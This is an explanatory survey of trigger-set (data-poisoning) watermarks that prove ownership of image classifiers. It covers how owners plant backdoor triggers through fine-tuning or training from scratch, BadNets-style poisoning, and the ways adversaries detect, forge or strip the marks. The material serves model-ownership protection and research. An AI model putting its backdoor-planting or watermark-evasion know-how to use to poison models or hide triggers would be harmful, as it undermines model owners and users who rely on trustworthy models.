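# Data-poisoning watermarks for image classifiers and their reliance on fine-tuning

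## Model ownership, data poisoning and fine-tuning

A data-poisoning watermark lets the owner of a machine-learning model recognise copies of it. The owner picks a small set of images, pairs each one with a secret and usually wrong label, and trains the model until it gives those labels. An independently trained model will rarely make the same mistakes, so someone else's model that makes most of them is probably a copy. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories.

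The trigger set consists of images and the secret labels the owner chose for them. Embedding the watermark means training the owner's classifier, called the protected model, to give those labels. Verification means querying a suspect model, run by someone else, with the trigger set and judging whether the matches could be chance. Researchers also query an unmarked model, trained independently and without the watermark, to measure how often matches occur by chance. Trigger accuracy is the share of trigger images on which a model gives the owner's chosen label, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test images.

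### Image classifiers and their training

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each category, or class. Inside it is a neural network, a chain of layers that multiply their input by adjustable numbers, the weights, and pass the result through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a raw score $z_i$ for every class $i$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

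$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability. If a classifier with three classes gives a photograph a score of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", softmax converts these scores into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the answer is "cat". A company that sells access to a classifier over the internet may return all the probabilities or only the top label. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a systematic test of watermarks for image classifiers, assume that the company returns all of them. More recent schemes often need less. *DeepTracer* (2025), for example, describes an ownership check for image classifiers that needs only the top label.

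Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a measure of error, for classifiers normally the cross-entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the class on the image's label and 0 for all the others, so the cross-entropy reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. For the photograph above, it is about 0.41 if the label is "cat" and about 2.41 if the label is "ship". The training algorithm, gradient descent, makes a small change to each weight to lower the cross-entropy on a batch of images, then moves on to the next batch. It doesn't check whether labels are true, so if the cat photograph appears with the label "ship" often enough, the weights will change until the model classifies it as a ship.

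Training from scratch starts from random weights. Fine-tuning continues training a model that already works, on the same task or a related one, and takes far less computation. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) reported in *BadNets* that training a large image network could take weeks on many processors, while fine-tuning an existing one for a new task could give excellent results after a few hours on a single graphics processor. Hardware has improved a great deal since, but the gap explains why an owner with a finished model would rather fine-tune it than start again.

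Three public collections of labelled images recur in the watermarking literature. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images per class. The ImageNet challenge set, unchanged since 2012, has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. It has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and researchers typically use them at 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times the area of a CIFAR-10 image, so a method that needs very little compute on CIFAR-10 can need a substantial amount on ImageNet.

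### The ownership problem

Owners lose control of their models in several ways. Customers can pass on or resell a trained network in breach of the licence, a case described by Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. Models inside phone apps are also exposed, because the file sits on the user's own device. *THEMIS* (2025) cites earlier findings that most of these models ship without protection and that outsiders can extract them. Models also leak, as the language model Miqu did on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024 (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*).

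An owner's options against a copied model depend on how much of it the owner can see. *Free Fine-tuning* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes the threat model shared by most work on trigger sets. The adversary has the copy, including its weights, and runs it as a service. The owner can only send images to that service and read the answers. The adversary may also alter the copy by further fine-tuning or by pruning (deleting weights that contribute little), and may process incoming images before the model classifies them. Lukas and colleagues add an attack that doesn't involve copying weights, in which the adversary queries the protected model many times and trains a new model to imitate its answers.

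Under these assumptions, a useful watermark must meet three requirements. It must leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, so that the model remains worth protecting. Unmarked models must fail the check, or the owner could accuse anyone of theft. The mark must also persist, meaning that enough trigger accuracy survives later changes to the model. Adi and colleagues exclude two cases from the persistence requirement. An adversary can always damage the model until it loses both the mark and its accuracy, and an adversary with enough data and computing power can always train a new model from scratch. No watermark can prevent either, though in the second case the adversary gains little from the theft.

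### Marks in the weights and marks in the answers

One early approach was to write the mark into the weights themselves. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, took one layer of a network and averaged its weights across the layer's filters into a single list $w$, so that reordering the filters would not disturb the mark. They then chose a secret matrix $X$. To read bit $j$ of the message, the owner multiplies row $j$ of the matrix by the list of weights, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

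$$b_j = 1 \text{ if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

To write the message, Uchida and colleagues trained the network on its usual cross-entropy loss plus a term that shrinks as each of these sums moves to the correct side of zero. They embedded 256 bits this way while training a classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10. With a matrix of random numbers, test error was 7.97%, against 8.04% for the same network without a mark. The difference is too small to count as an improvement, but the mark did not measurably reduce accuracy. Simpler matrices did slightly worse, with an error of 8.21% when each bit was tied to a single weight and 8.37% when it was tied to the difference between two weights. The message remained intact after they pruned 65% of the parameters.

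Uchida and colleagues explain that large networks have many settings of the weights that perform about equally well, and the second loss term only steers training towards one that carries the message. Changing the weights of a finished network directly, without further training, harmed its performance. They therefore considered embedding the message during training from scratch, during fine-tuning, and during fine-tuning on the model's own predictions when the original labels are missing.

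The approach is hard to verify because it is a white-box method. The owner needs the suspect model's weights to read the mark, and an adversary who sells only the model's answers will not hand them over. Adi and colleagues also point out that anyone who learns the secret matrix can remove the mark, so the owner can safely use it as proof only once. Researchers still work on weight-based marks, as in *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025). Some recent schemes support both white-box and black-box verification, including *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), which concerns language models.

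The owner can verify a black-box watermark using only the labels the model returns. The owner sends the trigger images, compares the returned labels with the secret ones, and claims ownership if trigger accuracy is above a decision threshold. This fits the threat model far better than a white-box watermark does, and it is the main reason for the interest in trigger sets. The drawback is that the watermark has to be part of the model's behaviour, so the owner must deliberately train the model to misclassify the trigger images.

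### From backdoor attack to owner's mark

Deliberately training a model to make mistakes began as an attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) broadly defines poisoning attacks as attacks during the training stage of a machine-learning algorithm. The first known example it identifies is a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, while a backdoor leaves it behaving normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen.

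NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images, changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choosing, and trains as usual. The network learns the ordinary task and also learns to associate the trigger with the false label. In their street-sign experiments, a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign could serve as the trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so a customer who tested the network on ordinary photographs would not notice the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored classifier of US signs to recognise Swedish ones. The backdoor survived in weakened form, and accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was present.

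They use a thought experiment to explain why this works. An attacker could build one network to classify the image, another to detect the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the first network when the second detects the trigger. In their scenario the customer fixes the network's architecture, so the attacker has to poison the training data to make one set of weights do both jobs. Owners who watermark their own models can change the architecture, which matters for the alternatives to fine-tuning.

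Large networks have far more weights than their tasks need, and this spare capacity makes backdoors possible. Adi and colleagues adapted the backdoor attack for model owners, who poison their own model's training data and keep the trigger set secret as proof of origin. Wang and colleagues describe another early scheme, in which a CIFAR-10 classifier labels a handwritten "1" as "airplane".

Their formal definition is worth stating because later disputes turn on it. Let $f$ be the true labelling of images, $T$ the trigger set, and $T_L$ the function that assigns each trigger image its chosen label, with $T_L(x) \neq f(x)$ for every image $x$ in $T$. A model $\hat{M}$ carries the backdoor if, for some small error rate $\varepsilon$,

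$$\Pr_{x \notin T}[\hat{M}(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \in T}[\hat{M}(x) \neq T_L(x)] \le \varepsilon$$

The first condition covers ordinary images and the second covers the trigger set. Neither restricts how the model came to behave this way. Adi and colleagues say that the owner may implant the backdoor in a pre-trained model or train a new one from scratch with the trigger set included, though the second option may take longer. Both routes remain in use. For example, *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) adapts their method to a lightweight type of classifier and trains it from scratch on the ordinary data and the trigger set together.

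### Model, dataset and content watermarks

Two related techniques are also called watermarking but have different purposes. A dataset watermark protects a collection of images, which its publisher marks so that any model later trained on them makes a telltale error. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) does this for chest X-rays. A content watermark is embedded in generated material to show where it came from. In *SynthID-Image* (2025), an encoder marks finished AI-generated images and a decoder detects the mark.

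Dataset marks are easily confused with model marks, and Liu and colleagues point out that, for language models, both use the same logic of trigger and response. They differ in who trains the model. An unauthorised user who trains on a marked dataset embeds the mark unknowingly, whereas a model's owner embeds the model mark and bears any loss of clean accuracy. The names do not reliably distinguish them, since Liu and colleagues found the same trigger mechanism called "fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another.

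### The objection to fine-tuning

By 2022 the usual way to embed a trigger set was to fine-tune the finished model on it, and Wang and colleagues called this step "the biggest obstacle" to a practical watermark. They argued that fine-tuning changes the protected model's weights and inevitably reduces its accuracy on its original task, especially on a large and difficult dataset such as ImageNet, where fine-tuning well takes skill. They also pointed out that the owner of a commercial product that combines several models has to fine-tune each one separately, even when the models share a similar architecture. Earlier researchers, they objected, had tested their schemes mostly on small models and simple datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where neither problem would show up clearly. Wang and colleagues instead proposed leaving the protected model's weights unchanged and joining a small separate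 network to its output.

*Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) repeats Wang and colleagues' complaint that fine-tuning takes too many resources, but applies it to language models, where some researchers now edit a model's stored knowledge to avoid full fine-tuning. For image classifiers, the reliance on fine-tuning is less settled than Wang and colleagues suggest. They describe data-poisoning watermarks as embedded by the owner through fine-tuning, whereas the definition that Adi and colleagues gave four years earlier also allows training from scratch. The questions are whether the method requires fine-tuning the protected model and, if it does, whether that makes it unsuitable for large datasets and production models.

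## Trigger sets and how they are chosen

The trigger images partly determine whether an owner has to fine-tune, because the owner can make some kinds only after training a model. They also determine what the model must learn, how easily an outsider can spot or copy the triggers, and which ordinary images the model starts to misclassify.

By definition, every label in a trigger set differs from the true one. Any accurate classifier would match a set of correctly labelled photographs, so such a set could not identify the owner's model. In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, verification fails if even one trigger label is true. Some images have no true label, such as an abstract painting shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Adi and colleagues assume that a model labels such images at random, so any label the owner picks counts as false.

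*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) compares 11 schemes and finds that they differ in how the owner makes the trigger images and picks their labels.

### Abstract images with random labels

Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images and drew a class at random for each one. One image, for instance, received the label "automobile". A miniature version for CIFAR-10, with two ordinary photographs and three triggers, might look like this:

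| Training image | Label in the dataset | Unmarked model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cat | cat | cat |
| Photo of a truck | truck | truck |
| Abstract image A | automobile | bird |
| Abstract image B | frog | airplane |
| Abstract image C | ship | bird |

The last three answers are invented, since an unmarked model has no right answer to find and its choice is close to arbitrary.

When trigger images have randomly assigned labels, one image's label doesn't help predict another's, so the network must memorise each pair separately. Large networks can do this. Adi and colleagues reached 100% trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while their unmarked models scored 7%, 1% and 0%, about what guessing would give.

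Adi and colleagues deliberately chose trigger images that are unconnected to one another, so an owner who discloses some of them in a dispute reveals nothing about the rest. The drawback is that the owner can't make new triggers after embedding, because the network has learned nothing about abstract images beyond the original 100. Adi and colleagues also warn that a very large set would reduce the model's accuracy.

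### One pattern and one target class

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed three designs in which the triggers share a feature. Later researchers call these designs content, noise and unrelated. In the content design, the owner adds something meaningful, such as the word "TEST", to ordinary images. In the noise design, the owner adds random changes to the pixel values. The unrelated design uses images from outside the classifier's task, like the handwritten "1" that Wang and colleagues described. Within each design, all the triggers carry the same false label, the target class.

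The table shows a five-row dataset for each design, with "airplane" as the target class:

| Row | Content | Noise | Unrelated | Label in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photo of a truck | Photo of a truck | Photo of a truck | truck |
| 2 | Photo of car A | Photo of car A | Photo of car A | automobile |
| 3 | Car A with "TEST" | Car A with noise | Handwritten "1" | airplane |
| 4 | Car B with "TEST" | Car B with noise | Another "1" | airplane |
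| 5 | Car C with "TEST" | Car C with noise | A third "1" | airplane |

An unmarked model would classify the cars with "TEST" as automobiles, because a short word leaves most of the car visible. It would usually do the same with the noisy cars, although heavy noise makes any classifier less reliable. It would assign the handwritten digits some arbitrary class, and might well assign all three the same one because they look alike. If that class were "airplane", the unmarked model would match the trigger label on every digit, which is unlikely to happen with 100 unconnected images.

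In the content design, rows 2 and 3 show the same car with different labels and differ only in the word "TEST". The network can fit both rows only by treating "TEST" as a sign for "airplane", so it learns a rule instead of a list of exceptions. The rule also applies to images that were not in the training data. When Li and Zhang (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, added "TEST" to new images, a marked model gave the secret label more than 91% of the time.

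Li and Zhang ran this test as an attack, to show that an outsider who intercepts a few triggers can produce more and claim the model. The owner can also produce as many new triggers as needed this way. But disclosing a single image reveals the whole rule, whereas disclosing one of Adi and colleagues' abstract images uses up only that image. Lee and colleagues tested an outsider who has the stolen model and knows the type of watermark but has seen no triggers. Their image generator imitated the noise design closely but did poorly with added content.

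A shared pattern can also damage the model's accuracy on a whole class. Lukas and colleagues rebuilt the content design with a white square in the corner, relabelling cats as dogs on CIFAR-10 and tiger sharks as stingrays on ImageNet. The larger of the two squares they tried on ImageNet was 128 pixels wide, which covers about a third of a 224-pixel image. They observed that a model could unlearn an entire class during embedding. This is likely because the network ties the false label partly to the shark as well as to the square. Losing one class could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but only by about 0.1 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Such a small drop is easy to miss, and Lukas and colleagues recommend checking accuracy class by class. Abstract images with random labels should do less of this damage, because they show no real object and their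 labels are spread over many classes.

### Images near the decision boundary

Frontier stitching, proposed by Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, takes a different approach. It uses adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person barely notices, yet enough to change a classifier's answer. Le Merrer and colleagues make them with the fast gradient sign method:

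$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the model's error on image $x$ with true label $y$. Every pixel value changes by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the error. This pushes the image towards a decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches from one class to another.

Some of the altered images fool the owner's model, and others come close to the boundary without crossing it. The owner puts equal numbers of each in the trigger set, labels them all correctly, and fine-tunes the model until it classifies every one correctly. The four altered digits below come from an example by Le Merrer and colleagues for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The unaltered 7 is added to complete the dataset.

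| Training image | Label in the dataset | Protected model before embedding | Unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Altered 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 or a wrong class |
| Altered 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 or a wrong class |
| Altered 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 or a wrong class |
| Altered 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 or a wrong class |

Frontier stitching is an exception to the rule that trigger labels must be false. It relies on images that are hard to classify, and Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked model gets about half of them right. The network has to learn small local shifts of its decision boundary from the images it got wrong, while the images it already classified correctly keep the boundary in place, hence the name "stitching".

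Adi and colleagues object that the scheme depends on adversarial examples fooling models other than the one they were made for, and that nobody knows when this happens. The objection is serious because the altered digits keep their correct labels, so an unmarked model that isn't fooled will classify them all correctly and look like a stolen copy.

Le Merrer and colleagues chose images near the decision boundary because they expected that teaching a model wrong answers to arbitrary images would noticeably reduce its accuracy. Later measurements only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that adversarial triggers lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 percentage points, while abstract images lowered it by 0.04. But on a set of German traffic signs, the model with adversarial triggers was 2.18 points more accurate than the unmarked one. The effect on accuracy seems to depend at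 least as much on the dataset as on the triggers' distance from the boundary.

Lukas and colleagues class frontier stitching as "model dependent" because the owner needs a trained model to compute the triggers. The owner can't include them in the data when training that model from scratch, so the design includes fine-tuning. The abstract, content, noise and unrelated designs are "model independent", so the owner can prepare those images before training and embed them either by training from scratch or by fine-tuning.

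### Hidden triggers

Most of these triggers look odd, and an adversary who recognises them can return random answers to the owner's queries. Li and Zhang responded with a blind watermark, one that people can't see. They train a small network, the encoder, to blend the owner's logo into ordinary photographs so that a second network, trained to detect the altered images, has difficulty telling them from the originals. The protected model is trained at the same time to give each altered image a randomly chosen label, so the logo alone doesn't determine the label.

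Li and Zhang made triggers from 1% of the training images, which is 600 images on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. Across 15 network designs, marked models gave the secret labels more than 90% of the time and unmarked models 9% to 13% of the time. To see whether an outsider could copy the encoder, they repeated the training five times, changing only the random starting point. Each encoder's triggers worked well on the model trained with it and much less well on the others, although in one case they reached 68% accuracy on another model.

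Other owners assign randomly chosen wrong labels to ordinary, unaltered photographs, so the images show no visible sign of the watermark. The network must memorise each one, as it does with abstract images, but this is harder because the false label conflicts with what the network has learned from similar photographs. For example, it must label one cat "ship" while still labelling thousands of others "cat".

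Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ComMark*, hide a shared pattern in the fine detail of the whole image. Their trigger is image compression, based on the JPEG format. They divide a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and use a mathematical transform, the discrete cosine transform, to describe each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. Each pattern has a strength $F$, which they round to a multiple of a step size $Q$:

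$$F_q = \text{round}\left(\frac{F}{Q}\right) \times Q, \qquad Q = \frac{200 - 2q}{100} \times Q_S$$

$Q_S$ comes from the standard JPEG table and $q$ is a quality setting above 50. At the setting of 90 used by Yang and colleagues, $Q$ is one fifth of $Q_S$. The standard table for brightness has 16 for the coarsest pattern and 99 for the finest, which gives steps of 3.2 and 19.8. A coarse pattern of strength 100 rounds to 99.2. A fine pattern of strength 8 is less than half a step, so it rounds to zero. Reversing the transform gives an image that looks the same but lacks some of its finest detail.

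They do this to 10% of the training images and label these with one target class. During training they also crop, rotate, blur and otherwise alter half of the images, both triggers and ordinary ones, without changing their labels. This teaches the network to recognise altered triggers and to ignore the same changes in ordinary images.

The resulting triggers are very hard to see. Judging by the similarity scores that Yang and colleagues report, a trigger image on CIFAR-10 typically differs from the original by about 2 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 12 for added text and 17 for noise. Trigger accuracy on new images was at least 99.7% for all four of their image datasets, so the network had learned the rule.

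The secrecy of the rule is less convincing. Yang and colleagues tested whether ten other image changes, including JPEG2000 and WEBP compression, set off the watermark by mistake. The highest rate was 18.99%, for WEBP on CIFAR-10, where an unmarked model already gives the target label 9.48% of the time. But ordinary JPEG compression is very close to the trigger, and many photographs are JPEG files. A customer who uploads one saved at a similar quality might receive the target label, and an adversary who guesses the design can make triggers with standard software.

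### Detection and image processing

A program can miss a trigger that is obvious to a person. Lee and colleagues built a detector using only ordinary images and measured how well it distinguished ordinary images from each kind of trigger. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

| Trigger design | Detection accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Detection accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) | Change in clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (points) |
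|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 98.62 | 89.20 | +0.12 |
| Noise | 99.64 | 90.30 | +0.23 |
| Unrelated images | 49.73 | 86.70 | −0.06 |
| Abstract images | 67.50 | 81.00 | −0.04 |
| Adversarial examples | 100 | 91.00 | −1.18 |
| Blind watermark | 89.40 | 87.10 | −0.30 |
| Ordinary images, wrong labels | 78.00 | 82.00 | −0.35 |

On CIFAR-10 the detector caught every adversarial example, though a person would struggle to notice them. It did no better than chance on unrelated images, which a person would easily spot. It also caught most of the blind watermarks. Li and Zhang had reported that detectors did little better than chance on these watermarks, and Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to Li and Zhang's test being weak.

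Detection results also depend on whether the detector's builder has examples of the triggers. Li and Zhang trained their detector on such examples, and it separated abstract images from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues used two anomaly detectors that had no such examples, and these flagged none of the compressed or abstract images. A score of zero on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a trigger is well hidden.

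An adversary can stop a trigger from working by processing incoming images, without detecting the trigger. Yang and colleagues report that the noise design survives cropping and rotation but fails when the adversary adds more noise or applies JPEG compression. Their own design needed the altered training images to withstand some changes. Under WEBP compression, its trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.56% with those images and 55.79% without them. Lukas and colleagues tested 11 schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that processing the input often lowered trigger accuracy but seldom removed the watermark.

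### The scale of the tests

Most of these experiments used small images and modest networks. Le Merrer and colleagues tested frontier stitching only on MNIST, with trigger sets of up to 100 images. Li and Zhang used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the largest dataset in the comparison by Lee and colleagues was TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Yang and colleagues used standard 18- and 34-layer networks on traffic signs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and face photographs. Their unmarked models reached only 66.09% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 52.37% on the faces. The 18-layer network that Adi and colleagues trained in 2018 reached 74.01% on CIFAR-100. Only Adi and colleagues and Lukas and colleagues tested trigger sets on full ImageNet.

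The number of classes matters most for designs that need many triggers. Marking 10% of CIFAR-10 adds 5,000 images to the target class, about as many as it already has. On CIFAR-100, the same share is ten times the target class's 500 genuine images. Yang and colleagues report only the overall loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is 1.03 points. On ImageNet, marking 10% would add about 128,000 mislabelled images to a class with roughly 1,300 real ones.

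## How fine-tuning plants the watermark

The owner embeds the watermark through ordinary training on a slightly enlarged dataset, made up of the original training images and the trigger set. The owner runs gradient descent until the model gives the original images their true labels and the triggers their secret labels. In embedding fine-tuning, this training starts from the weights of an already trained model.

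### The joint loss and the batches

The usual objective adds two averages, one over the ordinary training images $D$ and one over the trigger set $T$. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, give it in the following form, where $M_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $H$ is the cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} H(M_\theta(x), y) \; + \; \lambda \, \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} H(M_\theta(x), y)$$

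The factor $\lambda$ sets how much errors on the triggers count relative to errors on ordinary images. At zero, the owner trains the classifier without planting a watermark. At a very high value, the model learns the triggers at the expense of accuracy on ordinary images.

The owner can't compute these sums over the whole dataset at every step, so the algorithm works in batches:

1. Load the weights of the finished model.
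2. Draw a batch of ordinary training images and append a few trigger images with their secret labels.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of every image in the batch and combine the results.
4. Change each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the combined loss.
5. Repeat from step 2. Check trigger accuracy and the accuracy on held-out ordinary images from time to time, and stop when trigger accuracy has reached its goal and the ordinary accuracy is close to where it started.

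Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to each batch of 100 training images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One pass through the 50,000 training images (an epoch) therefore takes 500 batches and includes 1,000 trigger images. With a trigger set of 100, each trigger appears about ten times per epoch, while each ordinary image appears once.

Their procedure needs no explicit $\lambda$ because the mix of images in each batch sets it. If the owner averages the loss over all 102 images in a batch, the two triggers count for 2/102 of the total and the photographs for 100/102, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 0.02$. Eight triggers per batch would give 0.08. Hu and colleagues used 0.1 in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments.

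Two images in 102 sounds like very little, but they have a large effect at the start of fine-tuning. For a softmax classifier, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw score of class $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Suppose the owner fine-tunes a finished model on 100 photographs and two triggers, which are abstract images with labels the owner has chosen. The model gives a probability of 0.99 to the true class of each photograph, but only 0.01 to the chosen label of each trigger, such as "automobile". The gradient on the labelled class is therefore −0.01 for a photograph and −0.99 for a trigger. The loss is about 0.01 per photograph and 4.6 per trigger, which adds up to 1.0 for the photographs and 9.2 for the triggers, so the first updates mainly reduce the loss on the triggers. If those updates make the model worse on some photographs, the loss on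 the photographs rises, and later updates repair part of the damage.

### Two triggers per batch

Adi and colleagues also tried four and eight triggers per batch, and two gave the best results. They suspected that the reason was batch normalisation, a component of most modern image networks. During training, a batch-normalisation layer takes each value $x$ passing through it and rescales it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that value over the current batch:

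$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, which it uses when the finished model classifies new images. Abstract images look very different from the photographs, so they probably produce different values inside the network and shift the batch's mean and variance. Two triggers make up about 2% of a batch, and eight make up 7.4%. Adi and colleagues thought that the larger share gave the triggers too much influence and slowed training.

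They didn't test this guess, but later measurements support its premise. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023) compared the means and variances inside these layers for ordinary images and for triggers, and found a large gap. To make the mark harder to remove, it normalises the triggers with the statistics of a batch of ordinary images. That result doesn't explain why two triggers worked better than eight. A simpler possible cause is that going from two triggers to eight quadruples the effective $\lambda$, and Adi and colleagues did not vary the number of triggers and $\lambda$ separately.

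### Why a network can learn the triggers

Embedding works because image networks can memorise arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10's training set with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only 9.78% on new images, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.20% of more than a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues did not have to change the learning-rate schedule for either dataset.

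They also proved that a simple two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can represent any labelling of $n$ images with $d$ input values each. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so about 103,000 weights are enough to represent any labelling of 50,000 training images and 100 triggers. The CIFAR-10 network above has 16 times as many. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them or that the resulting model will do well on new photographs.

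In other experiments, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. This suggests that small trigger sets do little harm to accuracy, since 100 triggers are only 0.2% of the enlarged CIFAR training set. Designs that relabel 10% of the images may do more harm, although a consistent trigger pattern, unlike random labels, gives the network a rule to learn.

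Networks memorised images of random pixels faster than photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do, which makes it easier to give them unrelated labels. This is another reason why photographs with false labels are harder to learn than abstract triggers. Settings that suit the main task can also hinder memorisation. Their AlexNet network failed to learn random labels when they added weight decay, a common technique that keeps the weights small.

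More recent work measures how much repetition memorising takes. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on between one sixteenth and all of the CIFAR-10 training images. They found that the number of times a network must see each image to reach 95% training accuracy closely follows

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training images. With a fixed batch size, $a$ was about 35 for random labels and 10 for true ones, and $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in both cases. With $b$ at 75,000, a network has to see each randomly labelled image about 59 times when there are 3,125 of them and about 36 times when there are 50,000. It is surprising that more images make each one easier to memorise, because random labels have nothing in common. Attri and Guth conclude that a network does not store each pair separately, but they have not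 identified the mechanism.

If these figures applied to triggers, a model that sees each trigger ten times per epoch would need roughly four to six epochs to learn them. This is only a rough guide, because a trigger set is much smaller than any set Attri and Guth tested, and the model must still perform its main task while learning the triggers.

Larger sets also need larger networks. With random labels, the required width (channels per layer) grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4, so ten times as many images needed about 2.5 times the width. In another experiment, Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but gave conflicting and increasingly confident answers on new ones, so memorising the labels had not led them to a shared rule.

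### Why embedding can harm the main task

A white-box watermark can be stored in a few selected weights. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* that a trigger set requires changes to the whole model, whether the owner fine-tunes it or trains it from scratch. Photographs and triggers pass through the same layers, and no weights are reserved for the triggers, so an update that teaches the model a trigger can also change its answers on photographs.

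A small network built by Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, makes this concrete. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs class 1 if their sum is greater than 1. The watermark is that it must also output class 1 whenever the second number is −1. Its score is

$$s = R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1$$

where $R$ replaces negative values with zero, and a score above zero means class 1. On ordinary inputs this simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is exactly the main task. On a trigger it equals $x_1$, so the network gives the secret answer. The term $R(x_2 + 2)$ serves both purposes.

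Suppose an update strengthens the watermark by changing the multiplier of this term from −1 to −0.9. The score of every trigger rises by 0.1. But the ordinary input (0.4, 0.45), which belongs to class 0 because its sum is 0.85, now has a score of 0.095 instead of −0.15, and the network puts it in class 1. If that input had been in the same batch, its loss would have counteracted the change. Fine-tuning therefore has to include ordinary images, because a loss computed on the triggers alone doesn't penalise mistakes on photographs.

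Large networks have more room to learn the watermark separately from ordinary classification. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, some of which had a small white square and a false label. The digits with the square activated different and fewer neurons than the ordinary digits. They describe this as two sub-models inside one network, and the separation probably explains why simple triggers reduce accuracy so little.

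An owner who wants to limit the damage from fine-tuning needs the training data, which Adi and colleagues assume the owner has because the model's creator does the embedding. The owner also needs a suitable learning rate, the number that scales every change to the weights. If it is too high, the first few updates can undo much of the original training, and if it is too low, the model takes very long to learn the triggers. Adi and colleagues began training at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten every 20 epochs, so the last 20 of their 60 epochs ran at 0.001. Resuming training at 0.1 would scale each change 100 times more than in those final epochs.

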